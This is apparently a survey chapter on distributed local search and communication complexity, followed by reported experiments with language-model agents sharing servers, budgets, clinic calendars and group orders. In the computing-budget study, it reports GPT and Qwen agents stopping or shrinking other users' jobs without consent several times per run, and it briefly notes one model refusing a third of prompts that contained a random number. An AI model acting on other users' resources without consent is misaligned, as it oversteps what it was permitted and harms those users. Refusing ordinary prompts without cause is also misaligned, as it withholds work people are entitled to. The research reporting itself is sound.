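In the proof, one group of agents chooses an allocation and another reports Alice's utilities near it. If the first group moves to a neighbouring allocation, the reports may no longer cover that allocation's neighbours. Because the agents change one at a time, the missing reports alone could leave them stuck. Babichenko and colleagues solve this by having the second group report utilities up to two steps away, so the reports still cover every neighbour after a move.

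Testing whether a game has a potential function takes little communication by comparison. With two agents, any two states for each form a cycle of four combinations, in which one agent moves at each step. The game has a potential function exactly when the moving agents' gains add up to zero around every such cycle. In the earlier example with states a, b, x and y, the gains are 3, 1, 6 and 4, which add up to 14, so it isn't a potential game. Alice and Bob can test all the cycles at once with a randomised comparison that takes few bits.

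The difficulty remains even when agents can choose their states at random. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove that $n$ two-state agents may need $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ bits to find randomised strategies from which no agent would gain by deviating alone. They also point out that such limits apply to any procedure in which each agent starts out knowing only its own utility, whatever the learning rule or order of turns.

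### Dividing items

The same difficulty arises when agents divide a set of items, as the carriers divided letters. A division is locally optimal if no transfer of a single item can improve it. Babichenko and colleagues prove that when every agent's valuation is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, even two agents may need to exchange a number of bits exponential in the number of items to find such a division.

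The agents may have little reason to look for a local optimum. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect*, note that a locally optimal division is worth at least half as much as the best one. A much simpler method, from *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002), has the same guarantee. The agents go through the items once, and each item goes to the agent for whom it adds the most value. With ten agents and 40 items, this takes 400 bids and 40 notices to the winners.

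The guarantee holds because each misplaced item loses a limited amount of value. Suppose an item adds $p$ for the agent that gets it. The agent that would have had it in the best allocation loses at most $p$, since its bid was no higher. The winner's remaining items may also add less than before, but by at most another $p$ in total. So each gain of $p$ accounts for at most $2p$ of the best possible total.

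Both methods can stop at exactly half the optimal total value. Suppose the first agent values item 1, item 2, or both together at 1, while the second agent values only item 1, also at 1. If the first agent has item 1 and the second has item 2, the total is 1 and no single transfer raises it. Swapping the items would raise the total to 2.

More elaborate protocols can improve on half. *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025) lists what cooperative agents can guarantee with polynomial communication, where the number of bits grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

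| Valuations | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Submodular | The best possible guarantee is between 63% and 82% |
| Subadditive (a collection is never worth more than its parts separately) | 50% |
| Unrestricted, $m$ items | Of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so roughly a tenth for 100 items |

If every agent can describe its valuation briefly, they can all send their descriptions and calculate the best division. But Qiu and colleagues find that adding such agents to a group with subadditive valuations can make the problem harder. When many subadditive agents are joined by others that each want one particular bundle or nothing, the guaranteed fraction of the best division's value falls from a half to a third. The all-or-nothing agents force the others' shares to fit together in ways that take a lot of communication to discover.

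### What the limit means for global hill-climbing

A single step of global hill-climbing needs little communication even when the whole search needs a lot. Suppose 40 two-state agents poll one another about all 40 possible changes. That takes 3,120 messages, or about 125,000 bits if each message has 40 bits. Ignoring the constant, the lower limit on communication for the whole search equals about eight rounds of polling for 40 agents and more than two million for 80. Consulting more widely at each step can't prevent this growth, because the limit applies to total communication however the agents organise it.

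These are worst cases, though, and they require utilities with no simple description, so an agent may need a separate number for each of the $2^n$ allocations. The utilities in Vidal's sensor and target problem follow from a few constants and the targets' positions, which the agents could send to one agent. A network with 1,000 links and 10 states per agent has 100,000 link costs, which is also few enough to send. After that, the agents need more calculation but no more information, so the limit on communication is not an obstacle.

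Sending everything can even be much better than climbing. Kaznatcheev and Volgering construct networks of two-state agents that are nearly chains, in that they break down into a line of overlapping groups of at most four agents. From a certain starting allocation, climbing takes exponentially many steps, whichever improvement the agents choose each time. But the networks are simple enough that a method that doesn't climb can find the best allocation efficiently. If links join only pairs of agents and form no loops, climbing takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ steps for $n$ agents, or 820 for 40 agents.

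### Few neighbours and similar gains

Climbs are also short when all gains are of similar size. In *Distributed Algorithms for Potential Problems*, Balliu, Boudier and colleagues (2025) study agents that each pick one of two sides and want at least half their neighbours on the other side. The total is the number of links between the two sides. Every improving change raises it by at least 1, so a network with 1,000 links settles after at most 1,000 changes.

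These changes may have to happen one after another. If every agent is only just satisfied, one agent's change can leave the next unsatisfied, setting off a chain of changes across the network. To avoid this, the method of Balliu and colleagues has groups of nearby agents look for joint changes that raise the total a lot. This gives the group's members enough margin to stay satisfied when a neighbour changes. If the maximum number of neighbours per agent is fixed, a randomised version takes on the order of $\log^6 n$ rounds for $n$ agents.

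Agents could collect all the information in $n$ rounds, so that result is an improvement only for very large networks. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, $\log^6 n$ is smaller than $n$ only above about 600 million agents. The model also allows messages of any length. In networks where agents have many neighbours, no method can always finish in so few rounds.

For other utilities, the number of rounds in their analysis also grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible gains. The result doesn't contradict Kaznatcheev and Volgering's, because the long climbs in that work use utilities that roughly double from one block of agents to the next, which makes the ratio exponential.

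### Ignoring small gains

Agents can also shorten the search by ignoring small improvements. In a potential game where every utility lies between 0 and 1, $\phi$ can differ by at most $n$ between any two allocations, because at most $n$ single changes lead from one to the other and each alters $\phi$ by at most 1. If agents move only for a gain of at least $\varepsilon$, they make at most $n/\varepsilon$ changes.

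For 40 agents and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 4,000 changes. If the agents can work out their own gains from the others' states, announcing every change to the 39 others takes at most 156,000 messages. Once the changes stop, no agent can gain 0.01 or more by moving alone, although the total may still be far below the best possible total. Babichenko and Rubinstein's limit applies again only if $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

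### A few rounds of messages

Aldous's method needs few values for such a large problem, but it has to take its steps in sequence. Checking many allocations at once saves time but takes more messages. Brânzei and Li (2021) work out this trade-off for grids in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds*. Suppose two cameras each turn one notch at a time through 1,000 angles, giving a million allocations. Up to constants, finding a local optimum takes a million values in one round, 10,000 in two and about 2,700 in three.

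On the hypercube, Brânzei and colleagues' approach gives a simple two-round method. The agents look at every allocation with an even number of agents in state 1, then at all the neighbours of the best one. If that allocation isn't a local optimum, its best neighbour is, because the first round covered all of that neighbour's own neighbours. For 40 agents, they must look up about 550 billion values, compared with 13 million for Aldous's method.

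A few rounds of communication help much more when the agents need only a good allocation, not a local optimum. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) considers $n$ consumers and $n$ items. Each consumer wants any one item from a private list, and the aim is to satisfy as many consumers as possible. If all the consumers simultaneously name one item by a fixed rule, they may all name the same one. Naming a random acceptable item works better, and more rounds help further. The table gives the guarantee for 10,000 consumers who each send a message of about 14 bits per round, again ignoring constants.

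| Rounds | Share of the best possible number of matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 16% |

The consumers can use rising prices to get close to the maximum number of matches. In each round, every consumer without an item names one at random from those that offer that consumer the most value for their price. Each named item goes to one of the consumers who named it, and its price rises slightly. After about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the number of matches is on average within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

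Agents need some back-and-forth to reach a good allocation. *Welfare Maximization with Limited Interaction* (Alon, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proves that with short messages, guaranteeing any fixed share of the best matching takes at least on the order of $\log\log n$ rounds. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (Assadi, 2017) considers agents that want bundles drawn from $m$ items and have subadditive valuations. It proves that if they send at most a polynomial number of bits, a good guarantee takes at least on the order of $\log m/\log\log m$ rounds. Dobzinski and colleagues' protocol comes close to this bound. It takes roughly $\log m$ rounds and brings the total within a factor of the best that grows only as a power of $\log m$.

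## Language-model agents choosing between two servers

Protocols with several rounds work because agents can react to one another's earlier choices. Agents that choose simultaneously and without exchanging messages can't do this, and a group of them may waste a quarter of its capacity even on an easy problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed this with language-model agents in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

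### Sixteen jobs and a server that recovers

These agents use services instead of providing them. Each of 16 agents has one job. In each of four rounds, an agent whose job is unfinished either sends it to server A or B or waits. If a server receives more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which succeed, and the rest can try again in the next round. A job unfinished after the fourth round has missed its deadline. Each agent's only instruction is to finish its own job. If a finished job counts as a utility of 1, global utility is the number of finished jobs.

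Server A is down at first and recovers in the third round. All agents read the same status report, which describes the servers as they were two rounds earlier.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's real capacity | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A's capacity in the report | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B's capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The report is therefore wrong about A in every round, although the agents know how old the report is. The group could finish all 16 jobs only by using A while the report still shows it as unavailable.

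### Who tries the recovered server

Ezaki and colleagues ran most of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Groups of Luna agents missed 60.9% of deadlines when given the basic instructions, a compact status report and a summary of the previous round's requests. Adding 69 words about server A reduced this to 6.8%. The added text said that A might start unavailable, could recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay available. It didn't say when A would recover or suggest trying it. A reminder of similar length, which mainly repeated that the report could be out of date, reduced missed deadlines only to 51.6%.

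To isolate the first attempt to use A, the experimenters had software make the choices in the first two rounds. It sent every agent to B, so four jobs finished. The remaining 12 agents chose for themselves in the third round. Neither model chose A in any of the 1,152 decisions made without the description of a possible recovery. When the description was included, the share of agents that chose A depended on the layout of the report.

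| Share choosing A | Compact report | Expanded report |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.7% | 58.3% |
| Haiku | 1.4% | 99.3% |

Both layouts gave the same capacities, but the expanded one listed a separate observation time for each server, among other additions. In a further test, adding only the separate times raised the share choosing A by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. Layout also affected GPT agents in an earlier experiment. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that the agents synchronised when they read numerical summaries of one another's positions but not when they read histograms.

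Groups that were more willing to try A did not always finish more jobs. The two servers could finish eight jobs in the third round. Luna's groups used both servers and finished 7.5 jobs on average, while Haiku's groups sent almost every job to A and finished 6.1.

### What one success record changes

For the next test, software also made the third-round choices, sending one agent to A and 11 to B. One job finished at A and two at B, leaving nine agents for the last round. Some groups then read one additional line recording that A had completed a request in the previous round. The table gives averages over both layouts for agents with the recovery description.

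| | Chose A, no record | Chose A, with record | Missed deadlines, no record | Missed deadlines, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 17.6% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 14.1% |
| Haiku | 25.0% | 100% | 29.7% | 18.8% |

Haiku's agents acted on the record more consistently than Luna's, but their groups missed more deadlines. When all nine agents chose A, only six jobs finished. Haiku's groups did better when fewer agents followed the record. With only the basic instructions and the expanded report, 53% of agents chose A, and the groups finished 6.75 jobs on average.

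The record's benefit is less certain than it appears from the table. Ezaki and colleagues ran the test four times with the expanded report, and the record's effect on Luna's groups ranged from 1.83 more finished jobs to 0.25 fewer. It helped less when many agents already chose A without it. In all four runs, however, nearly all of Luna's agents and all of Haiku's chose A once they had the record.

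Fresher reports led to the same crowding. When the status report was one round old instead of two, it already showed that A had recovered, and at least 85% of agents chose A with or without the record.

### The last round

If $m$ agents request A and $b$ request B, the number of jobs that finish is

$$C(m,b) = \min(m,6) + \min(b,2)$$

| Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs finished | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B |
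|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 6/9 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 6/8 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 6/7 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 2/3 |

If eight others choose A, the ninth agent has a 6/9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Moving to B is best for that agent and also raises the group's total from six to seven.

If the agents took turns, knew the capacities and could see one another's choices, individual hill-climbing starting with all nine at A would move two agents to B, one at a time. It would then stop, leaving seven at A, because a third agent at B would have only a 2/3 chance there, compared with 6/7 at A. This split gives the best possible total, which global hill-climbing would also reach. Eight messages would be enough to reach it if the agents chose one after another and each passed a running count of the choices to the next.

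Selfish aims alone therefore don't explain the loss. The agents all choose at the same moment, and all nine read exactly the same text, so nothing tells any of them to be one of the two that go to B. Their answers can still differ, because language models choose their words partly at random. But agents with the same input all have the same probability $p$ of choosing A. If none of them waits, the expected number of finished jobs is

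$$E[C] = \sum_{m=0}^{9} \binom{9}{m} p^m (1-p)^{9-m}\,\bigl[\min(m,6) + \min(9-m,2)\bigr]$$

The average number of jobs finished is highest, at 7.40, when $p \approx 0.74$. Selfish agents who knew that nine remained would be in equilibrium at $p \approx 0.81$, where both servers offer the same chance of success, and would finish 7.29 jobs on average.

When everyone chooses A, two of the eight possible jobs are lost. Independent choice loses at least 0.60 of a job, since even the best probability of choosing A gives only 7.40. Selfishness loses another 0.11. The remaining 1.29 are lost because the agents choose A even more often than their own interests would justify.

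One possible explanation is that the agents' prompts included only the original total of 16, not the number of competitors left. When Ezaki and colleagues added to the prompts that nine agents were active, Haiku's agents still always chose A. Luna's agents chose A more often with the compact report and less often with the expanded one.

The experiment didn't include agents with a common aim, but an earlier one found that a common aim was not enough to make agents with identical inputs choose differently. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to minimise a joint loss of $(f - 1/3)^2$, where $f$ is the share of the group that takes part in an activity. Independent choices with a probability of 1/3 would give an average loss of 0.056. When all four agents saw the same random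 identifier, about 90% of groups were unanimous, and the average loss was 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When each agent had its own random identifier or number, the loss was between 0.04 and 0.05.

### The same numbers, distributed differently

The two-server study also included a test of this kind. All groups had the success record, and some agents also saw an unexplained random number between 0 and 1. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. Overall, each number appeared equally often in the two conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs finished, out of eight.

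| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents chose A 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they had different ones. Groups did better with different numbers because the choices of B were spread over the groups. In a related test, Sol chose B only if the number was above about 0.77, and even then not always. Agents therefore tended to split between the servers when their numbers differed and to choose the same server when they shared a number. Of Sol's 24 groups with a shared number, 17 sent every job to A. The other seven sent most or all of their jobs to B, and each finished only two to four jobs.

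The numbers did not change Haiku's choices, and Luna's small improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number. Without numbers, its agents crowded onto A, like those of most other models. Only Gemini's agents leaned towards B, leaving part of A's capacity unused.

An explicit rule also worked for Haiku. When agents were told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol followed the rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs, slightly above its long-run average of 7.37 because of lucky draws. The rule can't reliably reach eight because too many or too few agents may draw a low number. Fixed roles would ensure eight, much as index numbers break ties in MGM, but someone would first have to find out which nine agents were left and assign the two places at B.

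### When crowding does no harm

When all agents choose A, it is a problem only if demand exceeds A's capacity and time is short. With six jobs left instead of nine, A can finish them all. With nine jobs and one more round, A finishes six and then the remaining three. In both cases, Haiku's and Luna's groups finished every job they could. But when A recovered to a capacity of only three, sharing the success record reduced Luna's average from 4.71 finished jobs to 3.75, because it drew agents away from B.

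The experiments covered only two servers, one recovery and very few rounds, and the agents couldn't send messages to agree on which server each should use. In the tests without private numbers, every group in a given condition read the same prompt in the last round, so repeating those tests showed how much the models' answers vary but not how the result would change with a different situation or wording.

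More rounds do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A trip took $20 + 80n/50$ minutes on a road used by $n$ agents. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message added that many others might switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, and the imbalance lasted for all 100 rounds. Claude and Gemini agents also became more reluctant to take the suggested road but didn't all settle on the other one.

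Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split, including the groups that received the warning. Groups of 20 agents split more evenly when only some of the agents received the warning. When five agents were warned and the other 15 read only the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents were warned and 95 when all were.

### Request counts that make everyone switch together

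In the two-server study, the agents could also waste capacity when nothing was broken. In a control test, server A could finish six jobs and server B two in every round. Some of Luna's groups saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups that saw these counts behaved the same way.

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs finished |
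|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 or fewer | 2 or fewer | 2 |

After the first round, the counts showed that A was crowded and B was idle, so all ten remaining agents switched to B. The jobs were delayed by an average of 1.25 rounds. When the counts were hidden, most rejected agents tried A again, and the average delay was 0.83 rounds. Using both servers fully would have reduced it to 0.5.

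In the second round, if each of the ten agents had switched to B with probability 0.3, fewer would have moved and about 7.6 jobs would have finished on average instead of two. DSA uses random switching in this way to prevent neighbours from always switching together. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (2011) applies the same remedy to jobs that move to neighbouring processors with smaller loads. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* proves that $m$ selfish tasks moving simultaneously under a randomised rule can reach a stable state on $n$ servers in an expected number of rounds of order $\log\log m + n^4$, so the number of tasks hardly affects how long this takes.

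During the outage, seeing the counts helped because a successful request at A appeared in the next round's counts before the status report showed the recovery. With the basic instructions and the expanded report, Haiku's groups missed 19.8% of deadlines when they saw the counts and 74.0% when they didn't.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes an example of this difficulty that is familiar to economists. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 come. They know past attendance but can't consult one another. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because everyone goes if they all expect an empty bar, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd.

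Arthur simulated this with people who each had their own set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or the average of the past four weeks. Each person acted on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. If too many rules predicted a crowd, few people came, and people then switched to rules that predicted low attendance. If everyone had the same set of rules, all 100 would follow the same forecast and either go or stay at home together, as Luna's agents did when they switched servers.

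Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language-model agents on small versions of the problem, with three or four agents and room for one or two. If each agent decided at random whether to go, with average attendance equal to capacity, the bar would be overcrowded 26% to 31% of the time. Smaller models overcrowded it 54% of the time and larger ones 73%, although the runs also differed in other ways. Mori and Johnson argue that agents that reason alike about the same history make the same choice, and that some unpredictability protects the group. Agents may also come to choose differently after long experience. Whitehead, in *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, analysed players who learn from their own rewards and found that they eventually split into those who always go and those who always stay away.

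### Old information about queues

Computer scientists met the same problem when jobs chose among servers using outdated lists of queue lengths. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, simulated 100 servers working at 90% of capacity, with jobs that take one second on average. A job that chooses a server at random spends an average of ten seconds in the system. Going to the shortest queue is best if the list is current, but worse than random choice even when the list is only slightly out of date. All the new jobs go to the few servers that looked free and overload them, while other servers run out of work. Mitzenmacher compares this to shoppers rushing to a newly opened supermarket checkout.

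A much better method is for each job to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter listed queue. The average time is then 3.2 seconds if the list is one second old, 4.9 if it is five seconds old and 6.7 if it is ten seconds old. The method also saves messages, because querying two servers directly for their queue lengths takes four messages, while querying all 100 takes 200.

Varying the age of the information from job to job also helps, because jobs that arrive together then get different lists and make different choices. This works like the different numbers in Sol's groups, and late messages sometimes helped agents in constraint networks in a similar way. With a central list, each job can instead add itself to the count for its chosen server, which takes one message per job and works particularly well when full updates are rare.

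Mitzenmacher also tested selfish jobs that went to the shortest queue on the list while the rest followed the two-server rule. When the list was one second old and only 1% of jobs were selfish, those jobs took 2.2 seconds and the others 3.2. When it was ten seconds old and a quarter were selfish, the selfish jobs took 10.9 seconds and the others 8.2, both longer than if every job had followed the rule.

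Agents that ignore one another can do better with less information. *Asymptotically Optimal Load Balancing in Large-scale Heterogeneous Systems with Multiple Dispatchers* (2020) finds this for dispatchers, programs that each assign incoming jobs to servers. With ten dispatchers and 100 servers, using inaccurate queue lengths gave much better results than sending every job to the shortest queue. But *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021) attributes herding, where many dispatchers send jobs to the same servers at once, to dispatchers that don't allow for others acting at the same time, and has them randomise their choices to account for this. *Distributed Dispatching in the Parallel Server Model* (2020) presents a method of this kind whose results improve as the dispatchers get more information.

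## One agent for each user, or one coordinator for all

The agents choosing between two servers couldn't exchange messages, and doing so might have helped. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents, which each act for a different person and can usually message one another, with a single agent that acts for everyone.

The 77 scenarios are set in four environments: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. In each, users' requests compete for a limited resource.

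| Arrangement | Who acts | What an agent knows about the other users |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent for all users | All their requests |
| Messaging team | One agent per user | What the other agents tell it, and what it can see of the shared resource |
| Silent team | One agent per user | Only what it can see of the shared resource |

The silent team is the closest to individual hill-climbing, and the coordinator shares the aim of global hill-climbing. But none of these agents follows a hill-climbing rule. They read requests in ordinary language, judge what matters, and may make a change without calculating its effect on anyone's utility. The coordinator can also change many things at once, so it could escape a local optimum like the one where both servers offer X. It needs no messages because it has all the requests from the start.

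A team might therefore do worse than the coordinator because its agents lack information about the other users, have the wrong aim, or each leave the hard decisions to someone else. Paliskara and colleagues changed the teams' instructions and tools in ways that help distinguish these causes.

### The shared computing budget

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent that manages their computing jobs overnight. All the jobs draw on one budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

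The jobs start automatically and need about 15 hours. If nobody intervenes, they use 320,000 tokens a minute, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours, with every job about a third done and no results for anyone. One researcher's 40 jobs and five of another's ten could all finish on 99 million tokens, but someone would have to cancel the rest.

The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible value. Agents don't see the values, but the users' messages make the priorities fairly clear. For example, one researcher needs results for Monday's launch review, while another says Friday is fine.

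| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Messaging team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped the teams a great deal, but the messaging teams still scored less than half as much as the coordinators. With Opus 5, the coordinator did better than the team in all 22 scenarios that had usable results, but with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, the team did better in 7 of 25.

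The share of agents that ever tried to change anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. For Sonnet 5, that is about 2.6 active agents in a team of four but only 1.6 in a team of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Their lower scores were associated with lower participation, later starts and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

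GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't. Consent and the group's total also conflict in task trading without payments, where one agent's refusal can block a change that helps the group.

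Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Teams with a lead scored 13 to 57 percentage points higher than teams without one, depending on team size and the lead's instructions. When the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. It didn't matter whether only the lead could change jobs or it merely gave advice.

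Unlike the coordinator, the lead doesn't start with every user's request, so the team must have been able to gather enough information through messages. This suggests that the main problem was that no one was responsible for deciding. But every lead was also told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone". Adding a lead therefore gave the team a clearer aim as well as someone to decide.

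*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) provides separate evidence about making one agent responsible, although it measures safety, not the use of a shared resource. Naming one agent as safety lead raised a team's safety score by about 26 percentage points. About three quarters of that gain disappears when the comparison controls for whether the agents tested for, found and fixed problems. The lead seems to have helped mostly by getting the team to do these things.

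Agents that each pursue their own aim do not necessarily exhaust a shared resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that drew on a shared energy reserve. Each household had an agent instructed to maintain its supply, and the agents couldn't communicate. The reserve refilled at a rate that depended on how full it was. When demand was no higher than the fastest refill rate, the agents preserved the reserve. When demand was 20% above that rate, they requested an average of 1.21 times the rate in the first 12 rounds and depleted the reserve, although they could have cut some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users who gave enough weight to their own later needs would have preserved it.

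### A queue with room for three

In the merge queue, four programmers each want a fix included in a software release. Every fix must first pass automatic tests on one or two shared machines. The hardest scenario has only one machine, and the tests take 130 minutes but the release closes after 105, so the best plan is to leave out the least important fix.

The coordinator and the team's agents all had instructions to include the most valuable set of fixes and let the least critical one wait, so the team's agents were told to pursue the group's aim. At the start they didn't know how much the other users' fixes mattered, but they could ask by posting comments.

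Averaged over three scenarios, the messaging team achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinator achieved 92% and 93%. For any two fixes that it merged, the team merged the more valuable one first 19 to 49% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator.

In some tests, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's order of priority. These are the results for the hardest scenario:

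| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead, no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the order | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, and told to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead told the order | 45% | 67% |
| Team and lead told the order, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95% | 96% |

Knowing the order was enough for Opus 5 agents. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to give up on the last fix, so missing information was only part of their problem. Besides giving the agents information, the order settled in advance whose fix should wait.

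A lead without guidance made both teams worse, and with Opus 5 a lead did badly even when it knew the order. Putting one agent in charge evidently doesn't help unless that agent makes the necessary cut. The figures are uncertain because Paliskara and colleagues ran the tests that used the order only four or five times per scenario. The coordinator also never received the order, so it might have done better with the same help.

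### The clinic

The clinic's calendar is full, and between 17 and 52 people phone during the morning. To book an urgent patient for that day, an agent has to take a routine patient's appointment and move the routine patient to another time. Paliskara and colleagues count a case as a success only if both patients get a suitable appointment.

Every medical problem was run in two versions. In one, a man taking the blood thinner warfarin calls to say that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs a blood test the same day. In the other, he only asks to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent at the end of a call about her inhaler.

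| Model | Facts in one call: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

Missing information explains most of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol. When each patient gives all the facts in one call, that gap shrinks from about 36 points to 4. Missing information explains very little of the gap for Opus 5, which is 12 points even when patients give all the facts in one call. In 80% of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. The team's agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

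Teams that could send messages sometimes did worse than silent teams. With Opus 5, the silent team succeeded in 81.0% of cases and the messaging team in 69.5%. Qwen's silent team was ahead by 4.4 points, while GPT-5.6-terra's was behind by 3.2. Silent agents still shared a good deal of information, because they could read one another's notes on patients' records and see every booking. Sending a message also ended an agent's turn, which may have delayed bookings, but Paliskara and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

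Stricter instructions helped much more than messages did. The most successful set had three parts:

- Don't settle for advice, a waiting list or a later date before checking which of today's routine appointments could move.
- Act on what a caller says about another patient.
- Book the urgent patient before doing anything else.

With these instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. The Sonnet 5 team's rate rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above its coordinator's 74.2%. The coordinators didn't receive the new instructions, so these results don't show that a team is better than an equally well-instructed coordinator.

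Paliskara and colleagues tested three sets of instructions, all of which included the first part, the rule against settling for less. Opus 5 had nearly the same success rate with each set, between 93.8% and 95.4%, so that rule probably produced most of the effect. This suggests that the agents had the wrong aim. They had treated a later appointment as good enough, although the clinic's procedure already told them to give same-day appointments to the sickest patients. For Sonnet 5, replacing the part about other patients with a different rule lowered success from 91.8% to 82.9%, so its agents had also failed to use information that reached them through someone else.

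### Messages that arrive after the order

In the last environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people have personal assistants that place a shared food order or book a trip, and one user has a particular request. In one scenario, a man with coeliac disease left a note asking the group not to spend its $92 budget on the special gluten-free menu for him. Two ordinary gluten-free side dishes are enough for him, and they bring the whole order to $91.90.

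Paliskara and colleagues measured how often the final order respected the request, not the group's total utility. The coordinator's order did so in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. The messaging teams' orders did so in 44% and 37% of runs, and the silent teams' orders rarely did.

The agents usually sent the necessary message. In 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but in only 47 to 67% had it seen the request before it paid. Agents see new messages only after they finish their current turn. Agents that had seen the request respected it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for those that had not.

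Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies by repeating runs that had failed. Some of these runs would succeed by chance when repeated, so a fair test compares the results with those of runs repeated unchanged.

| Change | Request respected, Opus 5 | Request respected, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
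| Also notes on each item and confirmation by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

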